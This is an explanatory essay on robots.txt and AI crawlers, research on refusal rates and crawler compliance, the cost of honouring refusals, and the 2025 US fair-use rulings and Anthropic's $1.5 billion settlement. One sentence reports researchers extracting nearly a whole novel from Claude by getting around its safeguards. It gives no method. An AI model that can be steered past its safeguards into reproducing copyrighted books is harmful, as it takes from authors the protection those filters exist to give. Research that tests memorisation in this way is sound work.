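A well-behaved crawler reads a site's robots.txt before it fetches anything else. If the Cork newspaper wanted to stay in search results but out of training corpora, its file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the line below it gives the part of the site that the crawler should not read. A single slash means the whole site. CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name, so those may read everything except the subscribers' pages.

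Nothing enforces these rules. A web server normally sends a page to anyone who requests it, and crawlers supply their own names, so a scraper can identify itself as Googlebot or an ordinary browser. Owners can use robots.txt to say who may fetch a page, but *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for a successor, notes that the format cannot express what the page may be used for or at what price.

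Some developers get around this by running a separate crawler for each purpose. OpenAI has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for pages ChatGPT looks up while answering a question. In its file, the newspaper refuses only GPTBot. To refuse AI altogether, it would have to list every developer's crawlers and keep the list current. A site can refuse some of Google's AI uses by listing Google-Extended, but Google's main crawler serves both search and AI products. According to Chowdhury, Google's search engine supplies about 88% of referral traffic, so few publishers can realistically refuse that crawler.

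A refusal also doesn't remove copies that crawlers have already made. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but it keeps its old snapshots, so a developer can still download copies of the newspaper's pages collected before the refusal.

The same is true of pages that chatbots look up to answer questions. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the answers to identify which crawler had supplied the text. Many chatbots repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had seen. Once a search engine had indexed a site, adding a robots.txt refusal or even taking the site offline did little to keep its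 content out of the answers.

### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the public corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest contributors of text, and the researchers picked the other 10,000 at random. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of each site to trace how its robots.txt and terms of service changed between January 2016 and April 2024.

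Sites that refused AI crawlers accounted for about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. In C4, the April 2024 share was about 5% overall and more than 28% among the largest and best-maintained sources. Refusals rose most among news sites. In the group of top domains, they covered 3% of news text in 2023 and nearly 45% a year later.

In these figures, a site counts as closed if its owner fully refused any one of the organisations the team tracked, so they overstate what a single developer would lose by complying. Owners of C4's largest sources had refused OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic's for 13.3% and Meta's for 4.1%. These rates probably differ partly because owners didn't know which names to list. On 4.5% of sites, the owner had refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic told the researchers were not its own,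 but not Anthropic's actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

Terms of service were far more restrictive than robots.txt. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use. A site's terms and its robots.txt often conflicted. Some owners banned scraping in their terms but did not block crawlers in robots.txt, while others blocked crawlers but had no terms on the subject. Terms can also draw distinctions that robots.txt cannot, such as allowing research but not commercial use. A developer can therefore obey every robots.txt file on the web and still collect a lot of text against its publishers' written wishes. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent.

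Refusals have since spread, though unevenly. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most popular websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully refused GPTBot and 9.5% refused Common Crawl, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. News publishers refuse much more often. About 75% of those sampled in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had refused an OpenAI crawler at some point.

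Ordinary sites seldom refuse, and when they do, the owner may not have made the decision. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Only 1.3% refused AI training, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues, who counted text rather than sites, because the sites with the most text refuse most often. Lawenda identified who had written each refusal by comparing the files with the standard templates of shop platforms and hosting companies. These companies' default settings accounted for 78% of the Czech refusals and 71% of the Slovak ones, but for 20% or less in the other three countries.

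Where a company turned refusal on by default, between 60% and 95% of its customers' sites had it. Where owners had to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". A shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page has no more decided to refuse than a blogger without a robots.txt file has decided to agree. That matters in the EU, where the mining exception gives the choice to the rights holder. (Courts there have also had to decide whether a robots.txt file is a valid reservation at all.)

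### Whether crawlers obey

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on one of their university's busy websites. They put up four versions of its robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was the site's usual file, which closed three minor sections to crawlers. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third closed all but one section, and the fourth closed the whole site. Eight search-related crawlers were exempt from the last two. The researchers used the server's logs to calculate how much of each crawler's activity followed the rules. Under the total ban, a crawler scored 100% only if it requested nothing except robots.txt itself.

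| Crawler | Operator and purpose | Had the operator promised to obey? | Compliance with the partial ban | Compliance with the total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, live answers | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple, search and Siri | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, search | No | 90% | 20% |
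| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | No | 0% | 3% |

Averaged over all types of crawler, compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules, but in their study, those that collect AI training data complied best with the total ban, at 77%. The results are fairly encouraging for a newspaper that wants to keep GPTBot and ClaudeBot out entirely.

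The scores are rough, however. Of the 47 crawlers in the total-ban test, 15 never requested robots.txt, and others reread it so rarely that they may have missed a file that was up for only two weeks. Some of the violations came from impostors using a known crawler's name. The test also covered only one site. A smaller experiment, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), logged visits to two test sites that refused AI crawlers and had similar results for the large companies. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, six of the seven AI crawlers that visited obeyed the refusal, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored it.

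Website owners cannot use server logs to identify a crawler that hides its name. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of using such a crawler. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Cloudflare alleged that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity sent another that posed as Chrome on a Mac and kept changing its network addresses. A summary on sysdesign-wiki (2025) gives Cloudflare's counts as 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones, across tens of thousands of domains.

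Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs automated browsers. It also argued that fetching a page when a user asks about it is not crawling, because this doesn't build an archive or train a model and is closer to what a person's browser does. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells tools for blocking crawlers, but Seiden and colleagues later found independently that many chatbots present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

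Perplexity's second argument has some force about training, but it does not help a publisher whose reader gets the article's contents from the chatbot and never visits the site. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data showing that this kind of user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. The law on it is unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that acted inside its users' accounts without identifying itself as an AI.

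### From requests to blocks and prices

Publishers used to welcome crawlers because search engines sent them readers in return. Chowdhury collects Cloudflare's figures on how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends back. The ratio is about five to one for Google. For Anthropic, it was about 70,900 to one in June 2025 and still nearly 2,000 to one in July 2026. These figures exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because visits from mobile apps often don't show where the reader came from, and crawling for training was never meant to bring visitors. Even so, the imbalance explains why publishers want something stronger than a request that crawlers can ignore.

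Websites can also block crawlers at the network, through a company such as Cloudflare that sits between the site and its visitors and can return an error message instead of the page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Since September 15, 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default from pages that carry advertising on new domains. If a crawler has several purposes, Cloudflare applies the rule for the most restricted one, which puts pressure on companies to separate search from training. Network blocking is much more effective than robots.txt against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise, but it also gives one company's default setting a great deal of influence over what AI developers can read.

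Cloudflare also lets some sites charge AI crawlers through Pay Per Crawl, which has been in private testing since July 2025. A site can allow a crawler, block it or quote a price using "402 Payment Required", a response code that web servers had rarely used. Page requests turned out to be a poor measure of an article's worth to a chatbot, and in July 2026 Cloudflare began reworking the scheme into Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. So far that is an experiment with two small companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. The largest publishers have mostly negotiated licences directly with developers instead.

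In September 2025, a group of web companies and publishers launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which extends robots.txt. The site's owner adds a line pointing to a licence that software can read, and the licence can allow free use, require credit or set a fee per crawl or per answer. An honest developer can learn from it what the owner wants, but a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore the licence too.

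The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common vocabulary for AI preferences that would let website owners refuse training but allow search without naming any crawlers. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the working group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. A draft had failed to win enough support, and a summary on the group's site described the group as "back to square one". In their April 2026 draft, the editors, Keller and Thomson (2026), warn that nothing in it reflects a consensus. In September, after the new deadline had passed, Chowdhury still listed both of the group's documents as drafts. The group's charter also rules out enforcement, so the vocabulary will make owners' requests clearer but won't force crawlers to follow them.

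A separate IETF project, Web Bot Auth, would let crawlers sign their requests with a cryptographic key, so that no other crawler could pass as GPTBot. Chowdhury's proposal combines such signatures with prices and with a stated purpose for each request. He acknowledges that a signature proves who stated the purpose but not that the statement is true. No web protocol can stop a developer from training on a page it has already obtained.

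### What respecting refusals costs a model

Developers often say that a good chatbot needs nearly everything on the web. Three academic projects have trained models under stricter rules.

| Project | Text it used | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Web pages, minus sites refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 | 1.5 billion | 100 billion to 1.7 trillion |
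| Comma | Only public-domain and openly licensed text | 7 billion | 1 trillion and 2 trillion |
| Apertus | Open datasets, minus sites refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 | 8 billion and 70 billion | 15 trillion |

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two otherwise identical models, one trained on a corpus of educational web pages and the other on the same corpus without any site that refused AI crawlers. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the tokens. Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the other 42.8%, so respecting the refusals did not measurably reduce performance. Removing a further 1,158 news sites made almost no difference either.

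Medicine was an exception. The team took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it a little further, both with and without pages from medical publishers that had refused. Those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical research score did not improve, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

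The refusals may have affected model performance so little partly because they removed so little content. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for runs of 50 words that also appeared in *New York Times* articles, and found matches in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% in the reduced one. Removing the newspaper's site and the other refused pages cut the matches by only a quarter, because blogs and other sites had republished its articles. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can honour robots.txt with little loss of performance than that they could do without the refused articles.

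In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter standard by including only public-domain works and text under licences that let anyone use it for any purpose. Their eight-terabyte collection draws on 30 sources, including government documents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. To avoid text uploaded under a false licence, they dropped sources whose labels they did not trust and checked the thousand largest web domains by hand.

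The team trained two models on it, both called Comma. The one trained on less data, 1 trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because personal blogs and hobby sites rarely carry open licences. Open licences come closer to consent than a missing robots.txt file does, though Kandpal and colleagues concede that people who licensed their work this way may not have had AI training in mind.

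Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is the largest of the three. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied the refusals they found in January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013, so if a newspaper refused in 2024, its older pages were removed too. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They checked only the roughly two million largest domains, and if they could not retrieve a site's robots.txt, they kept its pages. They also skipped about 2% of tokens when adjusting the model's weights, which made it much less likely to recite passages from its training data. Apertus performed close to the best models whose developers publish all their data. It shows that developers can train a 70-billion-parameter model while respecting refusals, but nobody trained a second version on the refused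 text, so the effect of removing that text on performance is unknown.

These findings don't settle how much refusal affects the largest commercial models. The only controlled comparison used models of 1.5 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues say they do not know whether the gap grows with size. It might, because larger models memorise more and so could learn more from each refused article. Openly licensed text is also scarce. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 36 trillion to train Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that did better on most tests. Refusals have also spread since January 2025, so a developer that honoured them all today would lose more than 8%.

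### Archives, researchers and small developers

Many owners who want to stop OpenAI also shut out people who have nothing to do with chatbots. Longpre and colleagues found that, of the sites that refused at least one of the organisations they tracked, about a third also refused the Internet Archive and 83% refused Common Crawl. Some owners refuse every crawler to avoid listing each one by name. Yet more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive's copies allowed Longpre's team to study refusals.

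Technical blocks have the same side effect. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that researchers' automated browsers failed to reach 7% to 15% of 10,000 websites, mostly because of anti-bot software. Lawenda found that lists of websites drawn from Common Crawl miss about a third of the Slovak sites that refuse AI training, because many of those sites also block Common Crawl. Studies that use such lists will therefore undercount refusals.

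Small developers depend on free archives more than large ones do. Google has its search crawler, and OpenAI can pay for licences, but a university group usually starts from Common Crawl. Refusals may also make the remaining text worse. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

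Publishers can fairly reply that they have no obligation to provide training data, and that a small company's chatbot can replace their articles just as a large company's can. They also cannot keep their work from commercial developers while leaving it in Common Crawl, because many developers get it there. Groups without a large company's budget have also built useful models from the data that remains, including Apertus and Comma.

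The reply is weaker against libraries and researchers, who mostly want to preserve or study pages rather than compete with them. The problem here is largely that the format names crawlers instead of uses. Chowdhury's proposal lists archiving and research as separate purposes, so an owner could allow both and still refuse training. This would protect archives only if developers stopped taking training data from them.

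## 2025: the first US rulings on training with copyrighted text

In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman, the novelist Richard Kadrey and another writer sued both OpenAI and Meta for training on their books. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The companies argued fair use, citing the rulings on Google Books and Sega, but the Supreme Court had just made one part of that defence harder to establish.

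*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, decided in May 2023, concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that the portrait was transformative because it gave the photograph a new meaning. The Supreme Court held that a new meaning is not enough. The foundation had licensed the portrait to illustrate a magazine's coverage of Prince, and Goldsmith licensed her photographs for the same purpose. Judges must now examine each use of a work separately, ask how far its purpose differs from the original's, and weigh that difference against any commercial motive.

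Trial judges first ruled on fair use and AI training in 2025, in three cases. Their decisions do not bind other courts.

### A search tool trained on a competitor's summaries

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up with a rival search tool, asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to *Thomson Reuters wins 'fair use' AI copyright ruling* (Tobitt, 2025). Ross instead bought about 25,000 "Bulk Memos", sets of legal questions and answers that another company's lawyers had written using the headnotes. Ross trained its tool on the memos and never showed the headnotes to users.

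Judge Stephanos Bibas had planned to let a jury decide the case, but he halted it before trial to reconsider and ruled against Ross on February 11, 2025. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he compared 2,830 memos with the headnotes and court opinions and found that the lawyers had clearly copied 2,243 of the memos from the headnotes.

On the first fair use factor, purpose, Bibas found that Ross had used the headnotes commercially to build a product that did the same job as Westlaw. The second and third factors favoured Ross, because headnotes involve little creativity and Ross had not shown them to the public. The fourth factor, market harm, went against Ross because its tool was meant to replace Westlaw and the copying could damage a potential market for headnotes as training data. Bibas distinguished the Sega case, in which Accolade had to copy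 Sega's code to reach the parts that copyright does not protect, because Ross could have read the court opinions without the headnotes.

In his ruling, which Ross appealed, Bibas stressed that he was considering "only non-generative AI", since Ross's tool found existing opinions and did not generate text. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Sag calls this distinction murky and complains that Bibas ignores seemingly similar cases such as plagiarism detection. The complaint is fair, but a better reason to read the ruling narrowly is that Ross used Westlaw's summaries to sell a substitute for Westlaw, whereas a general chatbot has many uses that the books in its training data do not.

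### Anthropic's three uses of books

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from LibGen that June, knowing that both collections were pirated. In July 2022 the company added at least two million copies from the Pirate Library Mirror, which duplicated Z-Library. Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books, but it kept them.

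In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned files in a central library that it intended to keep for ever, and its engineers chose books from the library for training.

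The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the fair use question in his *Order on Fair Use* of June 23, 2025. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training, but Alsup followed *Warhol* and considered the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately.

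He held that the training was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative, because Anthropic had used the books to build a system that writes new text. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. This did not change the result, because filters screened the models' output before it reached the public and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing passage.

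The second factor counted against Anthropic, which had chosen the books for the quality of their writing. On the third, the authors argued that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books, such as by paying staff to write good examples. Alsup took this seriously but held that copying need only be reasonably necessary, and that a model needs so much text that using one book is about as reasonable as using another. On the fourth, he found that the training copies did not displace sales of the authors' books in any way that copyright law recognises. He added that authors have no right to a market in training licences.

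This part of the ruling depends heavily on what the plaintiffs chose to allege. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if Claude's outputs had been infringing. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude, but only by getting around its safeguards, so ordinary users may never see such text. An author with similar evidence about her own book could still argue that Claude's outputs infringe her copyright, which Bartz and the other plaintiffs did not allege.

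Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use on narrower grounds, because each searchable file replaced one printed copy and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the files with outsiders. The authors might have charged more for digital copies, but he held that copyright does not entitle them to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Under this ruling, a developer may have to buy a copy of a novel, but it does not need the novelist's permission to train on it, and the novelist earns nothing from the sale if the copy is used.

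Alsup found that all four fair-use factors weighed against Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that nobody can take any textbook they want by claiming a research purpose, because that would destroy academic publishing, and Alsup agreed. Anthropic had kept even books it had decided never to use for training, and hundreds of engineers could open them. Alsup found that each download replaced a sale and that buying the same book later did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

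Alsup also held gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, because a defendant has to prove fair use. The company had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into its training corpora and then taken it back. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library.

### Why Meta won

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against Kadrey, Silverman and eleven other authors. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the training rights, which belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher quoted a price. In spring 2023, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train its Llama models on books it had downloaded from LibGen. It later downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of shadow libraries. Altogether it downloaded at least 666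 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

Chhabria begins his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) by saying that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He still found that the first factor favoured Meta, because people use Llama for tasks such as translating text and editing emails, whereas they read the authors' books for entertainment or education. Meta expected at least $460 billion in revenue from generative AI over ten years, and this commercial motive was relevant but did not outweigh the difference in purpose.

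The second factor favoured the authors. Meta compared itself with Accolade and said it had wanted only the books' functional elements. Chhabria replied that a model learns from word choice and word order, which are how writers express themselves. The third factor favoured Meta because a whole book trains a model better than half a book. He considered the fourth factor the most important.

The authors relied on two theories of market harm. One was that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 tokens from any of their books. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' measurements for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The same researchers extracted so much of J. K. Rowling's first book from Llama that she would have had a much stronger case.

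The plaintiffs also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. If that counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

He thought the authors might have won on market dilution, by showing that Llama would flood the market with competing works. But they had not mentioned it in their complaint or in their own motion. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. The authors answered with part of an expert report about AI-written books on Amazon, which left Chhabria with four questions:

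- Could Llama write such books, or would it soon be able to?
- Would they compete with these authors' books, such as Silverman's memoir?
- How many sales would the authors lose?
- How much of that loss would occur anyway if Meta trained Llama without copyrighted books?

Without evidence on these points, he had to rule for Meta. The decision covers only the thirteen authors, because the case was not a class action. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, notes that his prediction about most other cases is dicta, or remarks not needed for the result. He left open the authors' separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of pirated books to other people while downloading them.

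The table shows how the judges counted each factor.

| Factor | *Ross* | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanning | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the work | For | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | For | Against | For |
| Market effect | Against | For | Neutral | Against | For, on the evidence presented |
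| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

### Whether training is like teaching children to write

Alsup and Chhabria both let developers train on books, but they disagreed about why. Part of the disagreement was over a comparison that the authors in *Bartz* had made. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that people may have to pay to get a book, but nobody could charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He used the comparison again when he considered market harm, saying that authors who feared competition from Claude's output were like authors complaining that schools teach children to write well.

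Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because a chatbot lets one person produce countless competing works with very little of the time and creativity writing normally takes, an ability no school gives its pupils. He also pointed out that a model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, unlike a human reader.

Law professors supporting the authors in *Kadrey* had used the comparison with reading to argue against fair use. If training is like reading, they said, the developer uses the book as its author intended, so the use is not transformative. Their argument exposes a tension in Alsup's reasoning, because he treated training as ordinary learning when he considered the authors' demand for payment, but as something spectacularly new when he assessed its purpose.

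The analogy does support the limited point that learning only pacing from other people's thrillers takes nothing that copyright protects, whether the learner is a novelist or a model. But a child who reads a library book makes no copy and needs no legal defence, while Anthropic copied each training book so many times that it said even an estimate would be impractical. Anthropic needs a fair use defence for those copies, and the comparison with children does not support one.

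### Market dilution

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory about six weeks before the two June rulings. It released its report on May 9, 2025, less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. The law firm thought the report should have some persuasive authority in court but was unsure how much.

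The Copyright Office reads the fourth factor as covering any effect on the potential market for a work. It reasons that if thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, fewer readers will find and buy the human-written ones that the model trained on. Musicians could also lose income if AI-generated songs take a share of streaming services' royalty pools. The office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". Meta had argued to the office that the fourth factor excludes competition from works that are merely of the same type.

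Alsup took the same position as Meta. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works but held that this did not matter, because the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. Like Meta, he cited the Sega ruling. Chhabria answered that Accolade had used only the functional parts of Sega's code, whereas Llama writes better because it learned from authors' creative expression. He reasoned that an AI-written romance still substitutes for a human-written one when someone buys it instead. He accepted that this kind of harm had rarely mattered in earlier cases, because one imitator writing one book can do little damage, but he noted that a model can generate millions.

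The wording of the statute supports Chhabria's view. Courts already ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, so the scale of the competition is relevant. But they have also asked whether the harm comes from something copyright protects. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit disregarded lost sales to readers who only wanted a fact. An AI-written romance that copies no passage competes through its genre, style and stock situations, which copyright does not protect.

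Chhabria's answer is that the company had to copy protected novels to build the model, and that this copying needs a legal excuse. His position is coherent, but it makes his fourth question crucial. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright books could flood the market just as well, copying the protected ones did not cause the harm. Chhabria expected such a model to be considerably weaker. Testing this would require training two large models, one with copyrighted books and one without, and comparing the books they write. Comma, a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, was tested by its developers on knowledge, reasoning and coding, but not on fiction.

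The harm would also vary between works. Chhabria doubted that AI-written books would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He considered gardening guides and lesser-known biographies more vulnerable than memoirs, and thought news publishers might have an especially strong case. Authors may find it hard to sue as a class because each kind of book needs its own market evidence. He added that non-profit training, such as for medical research, might be fair use despite some market dilution.

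### Whether the source of the books matters

The judges also disagreed about downloading from shadow libraries, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists among the main differences between the rulings. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a use that needed its own justification. Chhabria held that a judge must consider a download in light of its ultimate purpose, which for Meta was training. He wrote that rejecting fair use by calling the download piracy assumes the answer to the question before the court.

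Some of this difference comes from the facts. Anthropic had kept books it never intended to train on, while the evidence showed that Meta had downloaded its copies to train on them or to assess whether to do so. But Alsup also doubted, without needing to decide, that a developer could excuse pirating a lawfully available book even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. Chhabria said Meta's downloads would have counted against it if they had helped the shadow libraries, such as by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this.

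Chhabria gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. He admitted that she has less chance than Meta of getting what she needs elsewhere. Alsup's approach is more convincing for books that are on sale, because a developer can train just as well on a purchased copy. The Copyright Office likewise concluded that using pirated collections to build a training library harms the market for access to those works.

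### Why Anthropic settled

In July 2025 Alsup allowed Bartz and the other two writers to represent the owners of eligible books that Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. The final list contained 482,460 works. The ruling greatly increased the sum at stake because American copyright owners can ask for statutory damages, which a jury sets for each work without proof of financial loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk.

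| Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The authors had good evidence that Anthropic had acted wilfully. Mann had known that the books were pirated, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". In his order, Alsup put Claude's annual revenue at more than $1 billion.

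Suppose Anthropic expected the jury to award either the minimum or the maximum, and p is the probability of the maximum. The expected cost of a trial equals the settlement when

p × $72.4 billion + (1 − p) × $0.36 billion = $1.5 billion

This gives a p of about 1.6%, so even a one-in-sixty chance of the maximum would have justified settling. A jury could have chosen something in between, but an average of $10,000 per work would have cost $4.8 billion. The authors had reasons to settle too, because an appeals court might have taken Chhabria's view of the downloads and left them with nothing, and Anthropic might have been unable to pay a very large award.

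### Approval, objections and payment

The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. He had worried that the deal was being "shoved down the throat of authors" and recommended an independent investigation of the lawyers' fees, according to press coverage collected by Currier (2026). After he retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case and gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

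By then, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the list. The judge overruled all 53 objections. The objections included complaints that the payout was too small and that the lawyers would get too much, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

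She partly agreed about the lawyers' fees, allowing $101.6 million of the $187.5 million requested, according to the Daily Journal's *Anthropic settlement wins final approval; judge reduces lawyers' fee request by $86M* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the court declined to hear. One of them, the copyright professor Lea Bishop, said that the authors' lawyers had not directly told the new judge about Alsup's recommendation.

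The high claim rate shows that owners wanted the money, but it doesn't show that they had agreed to the training. Veltman (2026) found in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some considered about $3,100 a title small compensation for what they see as a continuing threat. Many will receive only half of that because authors and publishers typically split the award equally, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025).

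Many other writers received nothing. The Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know* explains that a book qualified only if it was registered with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. An Irish novelist whose book was never registered in the United States would get no money, even if Anthropic had copied the book in the same way.

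Several people appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, nevertheless listed the first payments for the week of November 23, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund.

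### What the settlement leaves unsettled

In return for the $1.5 billion, owners gave up claims over the listed books for conduct before August 25, 2025, but not over future training or anything Claude writes. Anthropic did not get a licence, so if it trains a new model on one of these books, it will again need permission or an exception such as fair use. Under Alsup's ruling, it could buy a used copy, scan it and train on the scan without asking the author, but another judge might disagree.

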